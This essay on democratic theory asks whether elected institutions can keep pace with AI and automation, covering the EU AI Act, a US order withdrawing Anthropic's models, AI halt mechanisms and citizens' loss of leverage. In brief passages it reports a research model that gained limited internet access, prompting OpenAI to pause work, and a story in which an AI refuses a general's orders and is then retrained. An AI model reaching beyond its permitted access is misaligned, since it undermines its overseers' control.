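# Can democracy govern AI, settlements on other planets and concentrated digital power?

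## What does democracy take for granted?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as a method of making decisions that bind a whole group, in which the members count as equals at some essential stage of the process. The definition is deliberately minimal. It covers trade unions as well as states, and referendums as well as parliaments, and it leaves open whether democracy is a good idea in any given case.

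Most democratic national governments are recent. The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl (1984), in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, counted around 40 among some 160 independent countries. By 1999 he counted about 86 out of 192, though the number depends somewhat on where one draws the line. These governments developed under particular conditions. They had borders, their rulers were people much like their citizens, public business moved only as fast as people could talk and exchange documents, and the state needed its population to work, pay taxes and fight. Artificial intelligence (AI), the concentration of digital infrastructure in a few firms, and plans to settle other planets could each change one or more of those conditions. How much that matters depends on which arguments for democracy rely on them.

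### Elections, and what elections may not touch

In *The Past and the Future of Democracy*, Dahl (1999) listed the minimum institutions for democracy on the scale of a country. Officials chosen in frequent and fair elections control policy. Citizens can criticize the government without fear of severe punishment, find sources of information it does not control, and form parties and other associations. All adults who live permanently in the country have these rights. Dahl called these institutions "polyarchy" to distinguish them from the democratic ideal, which he thought no real state comes near.

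Only part of that list is about elections. Democracy, as understood here, has majority institutions, which turn votes into governments and laws. It also has structural institutions, such as separation of powers, independent courts and individual rights, which limit what any government may do, however many votes it has. The security technologist Bruce Schneier points out in *Reimagining Democracy* that voters cannot hold an election to put someone in jail, though they can elect people who make an act illegal. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that courts in the United States have generally deferred to the legislature, except when the political process appears to have ignored the rights or interests of a minority. The exception makes sense because a group that the majority has shut out cannot count on regaining a say at the next election.

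The rights on Dahl's list are part of democracy, because an election offers very little choice if nobody may hear the opposition. Some people therefore define democracy too narrowly when they use the word only for majority rule and treat courts and rights as a brake on it. Dahl also insisted that citizens be able to enforce these rights in court, which they could not do with most of the political rights in the Soviet constitution.

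### Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination

Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the power or skill to do so. A retired chef may know better than the other dinner guests what they should eat, but that doesn't give him the right to order for them. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy", as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) recounts. Philosophers disagree about what confers the right to rule. John Rawls based it on a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse for reasons open to all of them. Jürgen Habermas based it on the process of making laws, which he thought should involve real discussion among free and equal people. Joseph Raz's view leaves more room for rule by experts, because he considers an authority legitimate when following it helps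 people do what they already have reason to do.

Accountability is the duty of power-holders to disclose and justify what they do, and to face consequences for it. The treasurer of a sports club, for example, shows the members the accounts and answers questions at the annual meeting, and the members replace her if her answers are bad. The political scientist Mark Bovens calls these three parts transparency, answerability and sanctionability. A treasurer who publishes perfect accounts is only partly accountable if nobody can dismiss her.

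Non-domination means not being subject to anyone's unchecked capacity to interfere, even if that capacity stays unused. A tenant whose landlord could evict her at will is dominated even if the landlord is kind, and she will think twice before complaining about the boiler. A secure lease and a court that enforces it would check the landlord's power, which more kindness would not do. Philip Pettit, the philosopher behind this idea, also applies it to the state. He argues that government coercion avoids domination only when citizens share equally in controlling the people in power.

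### A bounded territory and a settled people

Majority rule cannot produce a result until someone has decided whose votes count. Political equality therefore depends more directly than any other part of democratic theory on a bounded territory and a settled demos, the group of people entitled to take part in a democracy's decisions. Dahl's rule of inclusion, that permanent adult residents must have full rights, presupposes a territory where they live.

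Democracy has difficulty deciding for itself who should get to vote, which is known as the boundary problem. Suppose a region wants to leave a country. A vote of the whole country may have a different result from a vote of the region alone, so somebody has to choose which vote to hold. Miller (2020) points out in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that giving this choice to another democratic body doesn't solve the problem, because someone must first decide who belongs to that body, and so on without end.

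One common view is that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. This explains what was wrong with parliaments that made laws about women's lives while women had no vote, and it seems to give people a claim to a vote when a neighbouring state builds a nuclear power station near their border. But Miller gives counterexamples. A hiring decision affects the candidates more than anyone, yet nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Workers at firms bidding for a government contract may have their livelihoods at stake, but they have no part in awarding it. Such people can demand that the deciders give their interests due weight, but that doesn't entitle them to a vote. A vote might not help them anyway, since a hostile majority could keep outvoting them.

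"Affected" is also hard to define. If it covers only people whose situation a decision actually changes, then who is affected can depend on the outcome, and so on who took part in deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if it covers people the deciders could have helped but didn't, then a poor person in South Asia is affected whenever someone richer buys a candy bar, because the money could have gone to that person instead.

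The other usual answer is to include everyone who is subject to the law that results. Miller prefers this answer for deciding who should vote, because laws backed by force shape a person's whole life and expose them to domination. A voice and a vote give some protection against that, though never complete protection. Robert Goodin has objected that this answer includes nearly as many people as the other answer does. States now make laws against terrorism and drug trafficking wherever in the world they happen, so almost everyone is subject to the laws of many states. Miller replies that a purely hypothetical liability to prosecution abroad does not shape anyone's life in the relevant way. That seems right for most people, although people harmed by pollution from a neighbouring country would still have no vote there and would have to rely on their own government to negotiate for them.

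*Who Should Decide* calls the two principles the "front-runners" in this debate and notes that either would move democracy some way towards a global scale. In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Sarah Song argues instead that the demos should stop at the borders of the state, because both principles take too little account of the conditions that democracy needs. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) think the regress can be solved, so it need not be a problem for democratic theory.

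Miller concludes that counting the people subject to a law can determine who gets a vote only after someone has settled where the law applies and which matters it covers. He would settle those questions by favouring units whose members are likely to treat one another as equals and feel some solidarity, which often means existing states. A more conservative answer is to leave borders roughly where they are unless there is a pressing need to move them. In practice, borders have mostly come from history, and people have then used argument to widen the vote inside them. This history gives much less guidance to a community without inherited borders.

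### Rulers and ruled of similar ability

Dahl did not assume that citizens have equal talents. He described democracy as a system for people who are willing to treat one another as political equals while seeing one another as unequal in other respects. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) asked the members of any association to consider whether some of them are so definitely better qualified than the rest that they should hold complete and final authority. If none are, which is a weaker claim than equal ability, the members must regard one another as political equals. Dahl accepted that in some private associations marked differences in competence may limit how far democracy should go.

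So the argument depends partly on a factual judgement that the gaps among adults are modest. Critics have attacked democracy on this point. Plato wanted philosopher-kings, and John Stuart Mill, though he supported popular government, would have given extra votes to the educated.

Theories that defend democracy for the quality of its decisions also depend on this condition, which Rost calls "cognitive comparability". Hélène Landemore's version draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a random group from a large pool of limited problem-solvers typically does better than a group of the pool's best members, because the random group is more varied. Critics dispute both the theorem and her use of it. Even if it holds, the theorem compares only members of the same pool, so it does not cover an outsider with a quite different order of ability. Accountability also depends on comparability,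 since a legislature that cannot follow what its agency is doing can hardly tell when to dismiss the agency's head. Whether people can legitimately live under a mind they cannot follow depends on how much of this theory still holds without comparability.

### Time, numbers and distance

Deliberation takes time, and so does accountability, since voters have to hear of a decision, argue about it and react while they can still make a difference. Even the case for majority rule depends on how long decisions take. In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagined founders choosing a voting rule out of self-interest. Unanimity would protect each founder from being harmed by the others' decisions, but the haggling would be endless, so they would settle for something close to a majority.

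Dahl calculated how human pace limits discussion in a large population. If each of 10,000 citizens spoke for ten minutes, a meeting would last 208 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, it would last 625. He knew that most people at a meeting do not want to speak, and records from 1,129 Vermont town meetings support this. On average, 19 percent of eligible voters attended and 7 percent spoke. Representatives also lack the time to hear everyone. A member of the US House of Representatives who gave ten minutes to each adult in a district of 400,000 would need more than twenty years of eight-hour days, with no days off.

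Dahl called this the law of time and numbers. The more citizens a democracy has, the less each can take part directly and the more they must delegate. The weight of a vote also shrinks, from one in a hundred in a village assembly to one in hundreds of thousands in that congressional district. In exchange, citizens get a government large enough to deal with large problems. Athens governed itself by assembly and lost its independence to Philip of Macedon. Venice, the last great city-state republic, fell to Napoleon in 1797 without resistance. Dahl saw no way out of the dilemma between participation and effectiveness, and he thought it got worse above the level of the nation. The European Union has elections and a parliament, yet in his view its crucial decisions came mainly from bargaining among political and bureaucratic elites.

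Schneier instead traces representation to its eighteenth-century designers' assumption that travel and communication were hard. He calls representative government "a hack to get around technological limitations". People in one place chose one person among them to travel to a distant legislature and make laws in their name. Electoral districts followed geography because nothing else was practical, and European countries and the early American states were about as large as anyone could then govern. He suggests that, with those limits gone, representatives could represent an age group or people with a randomly chosen set of birthdays. His essay came out of three annual workshops of about fifty people each, which produced questions but no agreed answers.

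If citizens delegate because of distance, fast communication has already removed the reason, and the old institutions survive largely out of habit. If they delegate because time is limited and there are too many people, a better network changes much less. Dahl argued in 1984 that electronics might abolish the barriers of space, but that the limits of time would remain. He seems to have the stronger case on why citizens delegate at all, and Schneier on why they delegate by district and for terms of several years. Schneier also offers an idea for dealing with limited time. He imagines an AI device in each person's pocket that votes for its owner thousands of times a day, based on preferences it has inferred. Citizens would save time because most of this voting would happen without their attention.

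### Rulers who need their citizens

Many of the practical arguments for democracy are about incentives. Mill held that when every subject has a share of power, rulers must take more people's interests into account. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The usual explanation is that politicians who face elections and newspapers have reason to feed the poor. After African Americans regained the vote in 1965, they got many more benefits from the state.

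All of this assumes that officials fear losing office and will leave when they lose. Constitutions and habit help explain why they do, and so does citizen leverage, the influence people have because rulers need their work, taxes, military service or obedience. Dahl gave this some support when he credited market economies with enlarging the middle class, which then demanded education, property rights and the rule of law. But he listed the middle class's growth among several causes of democracy's spread, including the failures of military dictatorships and the collapse of the Soviet Union, so it is uncertain how much it contributed. A further question is what happens to citizen leverage if machines do most of the work.

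Arguments for democracy based on equality do not require rulers to depend on the people they rule. If people have a right to an equal say, they have it even when a ruler can do without them, though such a ruler has less reason to honour it.

### Telling extension from replacement

When these conditions weaken, reformers can extend democracy by adding institutions while citizens keep the final say, or replace it by moving the final say elsewhere. A good way to distinguish the two is to check whether citizens can still remove those who decide and undo their decisions after the change. This is a better test than a scheme's label, because almost any scheme can keep a parliament for show.

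The test builds on Dahl's distinction between delegation and what he called alienation of authority. Parliament delegates when it hands decisions to an agency that it controls. If the demos cannot adequately control the agency in practice, authority has been alienated, even if the law provides for that control. An independent central bank usually counts as delegation because, although voters cannot sack its governor, their representatives can monitor its performance and rewrite its mandate.

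Dahl was less sure about Norway in the 1960s. The political scientist Stein Rokkan had found that the cabinet there was one of four bargaining parties, alongside labour, business and farmers. Elections went on as before, though in Rokkan's phrase "votes count but resources decide". Existing democracies already fall short of the test in places, so it is fairer to compare a new proposal with them than with an ideal.

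Schneier's pocket device would pass the test in principle if its owner could switch it off and a majority could repeal whatever the devices had enacted. But with thousands of votes a day, few owners would know what to repeal. Citizens can still undo a constitutional right that only a two-thirds majority can alter, though slowly. A constitutional rule that nobody may ever alter fails the second half of the test, even if its purpose is to protect democracy.

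## Can elected institutions keep pace with AI?

Elected institutions can be too slow for AI in two ways. A legislature may pass a law after the technology has changed, so the law describes something people no longer use. Or a machine may finish acting before anyone can review what it is doing.

A quicker legislature would help only when laws come late, not when events move too fast for officials to intervene. On August 1, 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, made about four million trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already required brokers to have controls against this kind of accident, and it later fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule. But no official could have stepped in during those 45 minutes, and Knight's own staff did not find the fault in time. Distance can also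 keep officials from intervening in time, since a signal takes minutes to reach another planet.

### Why speed favours executives

In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), the political scientist William Scheuerman argued that rapid change also affects who governs. People write constitutions to last, but when technology and working life change within a generation, the rules go out of date sooner and somebody has to adapt them. The US amendment procedure is deliberately slow, and as few as 13 of the 99 state legislative chambers can block an amendment. Franklin Roosevelt rejected that route for the New Deal, saying, "We can no longer afford the luxury of twenty-year lags."

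Legislatures can act faster than that, but their slowness is part of the case for letting them decide. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist 70* that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement makes legislators deliberate. By contrast, he wanted the president to be one person, capable of "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch".

Scheuerman reasons that if the executive can act fastest, and a fast-changing society rewards fast action, the executive will tend to take over adapting the rules. This can happen even if nobody sets out to weaken the legislature. Presidents also have a reason to exaggerate or invent emergencies, since speed matters most in an emergency. Scheuerman later extended the argument to the general balance between executives, legislatures and courts in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*.

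Scheuerman wrote that only systematic empirical research could show whether acceleration really contributes to the growth of executive power, which has other possible causes, such as war. In *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a plan for research on this question, Kees van Kersbergen repeats the complaint that the theory of social acceleration lacks causal and empirical precision. Scheuerman also doubted his own premise that the executive acts quickly, since a modern executive consists of many agencies that often compete, and even dictatorships can be sluggish. Citizens no longer wait weeks for a letter, so public deliberation may not have to be as slow as Hamilton assumed. AI tools might speed it up further, though Dahl's law of time and numbers would still apply.

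### How far AI moves in 24 months

One measure of how fast AI is changing comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal with little supervision. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

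Suppose a law takes 24 months to go from first draft to taking effect. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times in that period, growing roughly 100-fold. A horizon of 27 hours would become about 2,700 hours, or some sixteen months of full-time work.

The factor of 100 is less certain than the doubling time used to calculate it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Because growth compounds, a doubling time 10 percent longer would lower the factor to about 67, and one 10 percent shorter would raise it to about 170. METR's original estimate of the long-run trend was one doubling every six or seven months, which would give a factor of only 11 to 16.

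A hundredfold longer horizon also would not make AI a hundred times better at everything. In January, one of the measure's main authors listed its limits in a note published by METR (2026). Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Doubling the horizon does not double the work people can hand over, partly because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take more labour to fix. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people, so it is unclear what a sixteen-month horizon would mean.

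Work inside AI companies gives a further reason for caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Tasks that need judgement are harder still. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful.

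How quickly a law becomes outdated also depends on what it assumes. A rule that employers must explain rejections to job applicants works about as well whether the software can do an hour's work or a year's. A rule that a person must approve each step an agent takes would become outdated quickly, because longer tasks have more steps and eventually nobody could read them all. Schneier (2023) adds in *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* that governments mostly react to harm after it happens, which made sense when one person could do only limited damage. A late law is therefore most dangerous where the first accident could be very large.

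### The European Union's AI Act

Twenty-four months is quick compared with the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which came into force in August 2024. If METR's horizon doubled every six or seven months over that period, it doubled about six times. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Under the original timetable, most of the requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were to apply from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

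The Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were still working on the text. They added a chapter on these models before adopting the law.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and as late as August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A main reason was that the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. Private standards organisations write these, and they moved more slowly than the elected politicians.

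The Act fits Scheuerman's account only partly. Parliament and the Council kept control of the text for three years and changed it substantially, and the Commission could not postpone the rules without going back to them. But Parliament and the Council left much of the detail to the Commission and the standards organisations, which are further from voters.

### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

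Events in the United States moved much faster. On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to certain advanced models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the review as voluntary and lasting up to 30 days. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it shut the models down for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic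 "Export Controls Directive"*, the government had not published the directive. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

The directive's legal basis was doubtful too. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export-control law was a strained fit. The Commerce Department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that the directive amounted to the mandatory clearance that the executive order had disclaimed, "applied with even less process".

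OpenAI came under pressure as well as Anthropic. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the arrangement as de facto licensing with many questions unresolved. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

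This is close to what Scheuerman predicted. Within ten days the executive went from a voluntary scheme to a compulsory one, in secret and without a new law. But acceleration may not be the cause. Congress had given the executive export-control powers long before these models existed, and the administration already had a quarrel with Anthropic. The R Street Institute notes that in February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The executive might have acted the same way even if AI had been improving slowly.

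### Acting without a new law

Governments do not need a new law for every new technology. The law on fraud, negligence and discrimination already applies to people who use AI, and courts can work out how. This reduces democratic control to some extent, because judges decide what the old wording means in new cases, usually after the harm. Scheuerman worries that they may fundamentally change a rule while calling the change interpretation. Schneier would like courts to act even faster. He imagines an investor using a retirement account to avoid tax on $5 billion, and a court ruling that such accounts are not supposed to work like that. Such rulings would close loopholes quickly, but people could no longer be sure in advance what the law allowed.

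Legislatures can also let an agency update the rules. Under the AI Act, the Commission may add uses to the high-risk list or change the amount of training computation above which a model faces extra duties. Parliament or the Council then has three months to object and can ask for three more. Either can also revoke the Commission's power. Three months is less time than METR's horizon takes to double, and the process is much faster than passing a new act. It passes the test of delegation because elected representatives can still undo the result. But it requires someone in Parliament to understand a technical change well enough and soon enough to object.

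Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances evolved to work at human speeds and may not work at AI speeds. Among other remedies, she favours ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best AI systems. That access might help a parliament use its three months, but it would not have helped Congress much in June, when the government had not published the directive.

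### Halting machines automatically

An elected legislature is too slow to respond to a machine that acts within seconds, but it can decide in advance what should happen automatically. Stock exchanges already use this method. In the United States, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent it stops for the rest of the day. These "circuit breakers" halted the market four times in March 2020. Nobody had to make a decision on the day, because the exchanges and their regulator had taken the time to set the thresholds beforehand.

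A badly chosen threshold can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced stock market circuit breakers that paused trading for 15 minutes if the index moved 5 percent and closed the market for the day if it moved 7 percent. Traders seem to have rushed to sell before the next halt, and on January 7 the market closed after less than half an hour of trading. The regulator suspended the system that night, after four trading days.

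AI companies have begun to build their own halt mechanisms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a training or testing job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast for an institution, but Knight Capital's software, at its average rate, could make about 50,000 trades in that time. The 35 seconds also begin only after a person or monitoring program has detected a problem and given the order, and a halt cannot recall data that an agent has already sent.

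How much democratic control is lost depends on who decides when to halt a system. The thresholds for halting trading on US stock markets are public, and a regulator approved them. OpenAI decides for itself when to halt and restart its models. For example, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. A law could require systems for halting AI models and let a public official order a halt. The official would have much the same power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, so the law would need to specify the grounds for a halt and how long it could last.

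### The case for delay

Hamilton's point about legislatures still has some force. If the EU had adopted the AI Act within 18 months of the proposal, the law would have been finished by October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and would have had no rules for general-purpose models. The slower process gave legislators time to add them. In the American case, a few weeks of public consultation would probably have revealed that Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. The Commerce Department could then have decided openly whether it wanted a worldwide shutdown.

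Legislative delay protects citizens from hasty laws, but while a legislature deliberates, companies keep releasing models and the executive keeps using the powers it has. Delay therefore leaves decisions with people the legislature has not yet constrained, and it does little to protect citizens from companies that act hastily.

One answer is to slow the technology as well. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development should slow. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, explain in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) why the companies cannot simply agree to do this. Each company would gain from a shared slowdown but fears that a rival will race ahead, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other. Landemore and Tang propose that a citizens' assembly, independent of the companies and of national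 governments, should set the pace. The assembly would give the public a say it lacks now, although voters could not remove the assembly.

Another option is to let the executive act at once but have its action lapse unless the legislature confirms it. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 works roughly this way, letting a president use force for 60 days before Congress must approve. Presidents have found ways around it. In 2011, for example, the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not count as "hostilities". For AI, 60 days may also be too long. Anthropic's models were back after 19 days, so a 60-day limit would not have forced a vote on their withdrawal.

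## Will governments still need their citizens if machines do the work?

Automation could weaken citizens' leverage over their rulers by removing the rulers' need for them. According to the leverage argument, rulers conceded votes and welfare because workers could strike, taxpayers could withhold money and soldiers could desert. If machines do the work, generate the taxable profits and fight the wars, these refusals do rulers little harm. Rulers can then withdraw votes and welfare, or let them decay, with little risk to themselves.

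History gives some support to the first part of this argument. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, after a war in which many of its soldiers had no right to vote. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was conscripting men too young to vote.

The last part is less certain, because a right can remain after the reason for it has gone. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took votes away afterwards. But both still needed workers and taxpayers. Automation could remove the need for soldiers, workers and taxpayers at about the same time, which no country has experienced.

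### Staff and soldiers who can refuse

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In *Liberty by Design*, the programmer Jordan Fisher (2025) argues that much of what restrains governments is not written in any constitution. Officials can resign, refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, and a leader who expects a leak may never give the order. Most soldiers will not fire on civilians, especially their own. Oversight committees learn what agencies are doing partly from the agencies' own staff. Dictators also tend to choose loyal staff over able ones, which makes their governments less effective. Fisher calls these checks "implicit guardrails" and expects a fully automated institution to have none of them.

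A secret government programme is generally less likely to be exposed if fewer people run it. Suppose a surveillance programme needs 1,000 analysts, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent. If software replaces all but ten of them, the chance falls to about 1 percent, and it may be lower still if the government picks the ten for their loyalty. Even partial automation can therefore remove most of this check on the government.

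In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and reported it as one. Fisher uses him as his best-known example and says he refused to launch nuclear weapons. Petrov had received no order to launch, so he is a better example of human judgement than of disobedience. Refusing an order also does not always stop it from being carried out. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government imprisoned him and sent other commanders.

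AI systems might refuse orders too, since developers already train them to decline some requests. In a short story by Fisher, a general complains that his AI keeps rejecting orders as unethical. The government pressures the company, and the decision falls to the few employees able to retrain the system. Their colleagues don't know, so nobody can blow the whistle. An AI's refusal would therefore restrain a leader only if that leader could not have the system retrained.

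A ruler's need for people does not always protect those people either. The Khmer Rouge depended on Cambodia's people but, as Fisher recounts, killed nearly a quarter of them. This crippled the country's ability to fight, and Vietnam then invaded and overthrew the regime.

### How a threat of revolt wins concessions

People without jobs can still revolt. In a well-known economic model of democratization, this threat matters more than a ruler's need for workers. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich gave the poor the vote to prevent revolution. In his lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2026) sets out a version of the model that is easy to follow with numbers.

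Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the poor majority receives 40 and the rich 60. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share *m* of the country's output. The poor then take the remaining 100(1 − *m*). If this is more than the 40 they receive now, the rich must offer them at least the difference to prevent a revolt.

| Situation | Poor's income now | Share destroyed (*m*) | Poor's income after a revolt | Extra the rich must offer |
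|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt is fairly cheap | 40 | 0.4 | 60 | 20 |
| Revolt is costly | 40 | 0.7 | 30 | 0 |
| Automation cuts the poor's income | 10 | 0.7 | 30 | 20 |
| Automation also makes revolt much harder | 10 | 0.95 | 5 | 0 |

When *m* is 0.7, the threat of revolt isn't credible as long as the poor earn 40, because a revolt would leave them with 30. If automation cuts their income to 10, the threat becomes credible again because they have less to lose. In general, the poor gain from a revolt when the rich's share of income is larger than *m*, the share that a revolt destroys.

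This is a problem for the simple leverage argument. A worker who loses a job to a machine can no longer strike, but may be more willing to revolt. The outcome depends on whether automation also makes revolt harder. In the table's last row, automated police and surveillance have made revolt so hard that even very poor people would end up worse off by attempting it.

The rich can also pay for repression, which they will prefer whenever it costs them less than the 20 they would otherwise give up. AI could make repression cheaper by doing the work of informants and police officers. In Acemoglu's fuller model, greater inequality makes the rich more willing to repress, because a poor majority with the vote would tax them more heavily. Democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality, because the poor have little reason to revolt in a very equal country, and the rich would rather repress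 than accept democracy in a very unequal one. Automation that raised the rich's share from 60 to 90 would give the poor more reason to revolt and the rich more reason to repress them.

### Why the offer has to be a vote

If the rich need to offer only 20, they could pay it and keep political power, but the poor cannot rely on them to keep paying.

Suppose *m* is 0.4, but people can organise on the necessary scale in only one year in ten, at random. In a dangerous year the rich pay 20 and the poor have 60. In the next quiet year the rich have no reason to pay, so the poor are back at 40. Even if the rich handed over their whole income in every dangerous year, the poor would average only 46 a year in the long run, from nine years at 40 and one at 100. A revolt would give them 60 every year. Unless they care little about the future, they will revolt while they can.

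The vote solves this problem because a majority can set taxes in quiet years too. Ignoring the waste that taxes cause, the poor can then have 60 every year without destroying anything, and the rich keep 40 instead of losing everything. Economists call this a commitment device because it makes a promise believable by making it hard to break.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a constant threat of revolt makes the rich less likely to extend the vote. If the poor could revolt in any year, the rich would have to keep paying them, so the poor could trust the payments to continue even without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, built a welfare state without giving workers real political power, while Britain and France extended the vote.

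British history fits the theory fairly well. When Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, after years of riots, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Parliament rejected further reform in the 1850s, a quieter decade. A sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park came before the Reform Act of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927.

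Other possible explanations for why the elite extended the vote have different implications for automation. Oded Galor and Omer Moav suggest that the elite did so as part of a profitable investment in people's skills. If so, a fall in the demand for skilled workers would directly remove that reason. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico suggest that a wider electorate saved the elite from costly patronage, a benefit that would survive automation. Acemoglu concludes that some evidence supports the revolution theory but that much work remains.

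If automation is going to end the threat of revolt for good, people have the strongest reason to demand lasting rights before it does. But the vote will protect them later only if the rich cannot take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson's original model explains how a temporary threat of revolt can win people a lasting vote. It largely assumes that the vote will last, on the grounds that people are hard to exclude once they have votes and parties. Automated police could make excluding them easier.

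### Governments that live on AI profits

Citizens might lose their influence without any ruler trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how this could happen through many small decisions. A company replaces employees with AI because its competitors have, and a government agency does the same to save money. Each decision may be sensible, but as they accumulate, fewer institutions need people to function. People have influenced the economy, culture and the state partly by taking part in them, so their influence would shrink in all three at once.

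The losses could also reinforce each other. AI companies could spend their profits on shaping policy and public opinion, and the resulting laws could increase their profits. *Position*, a version of the argument written for a 2025 machine-learning conference, adds that AI could give states much more influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise against them. *Position* proposes some ways to slow the process, but stresses that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

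A government that taxes wages has reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that one funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". This resembles the theory of the rentier state, which scholars developed mainly to explain the oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf. Their governments sell oil abroad, spend some of the money on their citizens and collect little tax from them, so citizens have less to withhold if the government ignores them.

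*Gradual Disempowerment* is about humanity as a whole losing control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that it is hard to see how the leaders of states and AI companies would lose power as long as their AI systems do what they want. If states no longer needed their citizens, power would instead be concentrated in these leaders' hands. The difference matters a good deal for humanity's future, but ordinary citizens would lose their say in either case.

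*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. But if their votes still count, people who are losing their livelihoods may well interrupt that progress, for instance by voting for candidates who promise to tax AI or stop the building of data centres.

### Taxes, owners and winning coalitions

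*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that citizens' votes would still influence governments. If AI displaced most workers, most of the population would demand redistribution to avoid starving, and governments could tax AI profits and pay the money out. People would also remain the economy's main customers, so companies would still have reason to make what people want.

They also argue that the comparison with oil states is mistaken. Hazem Beblawi's theory of the rentier state applies only when the rent, which is income from owning a resource rather than from work, comes from abroad. He wrote that an internal rent, "even substantial, is not sufficient". In a typical Gulf state, the government owns the oil and needs only a few people to extract and sell it. AI profits would belong to private owners at home, who could refuse to pay tax or threaten to shut down production.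 A government would depend on these owners much as it now depends on workers.

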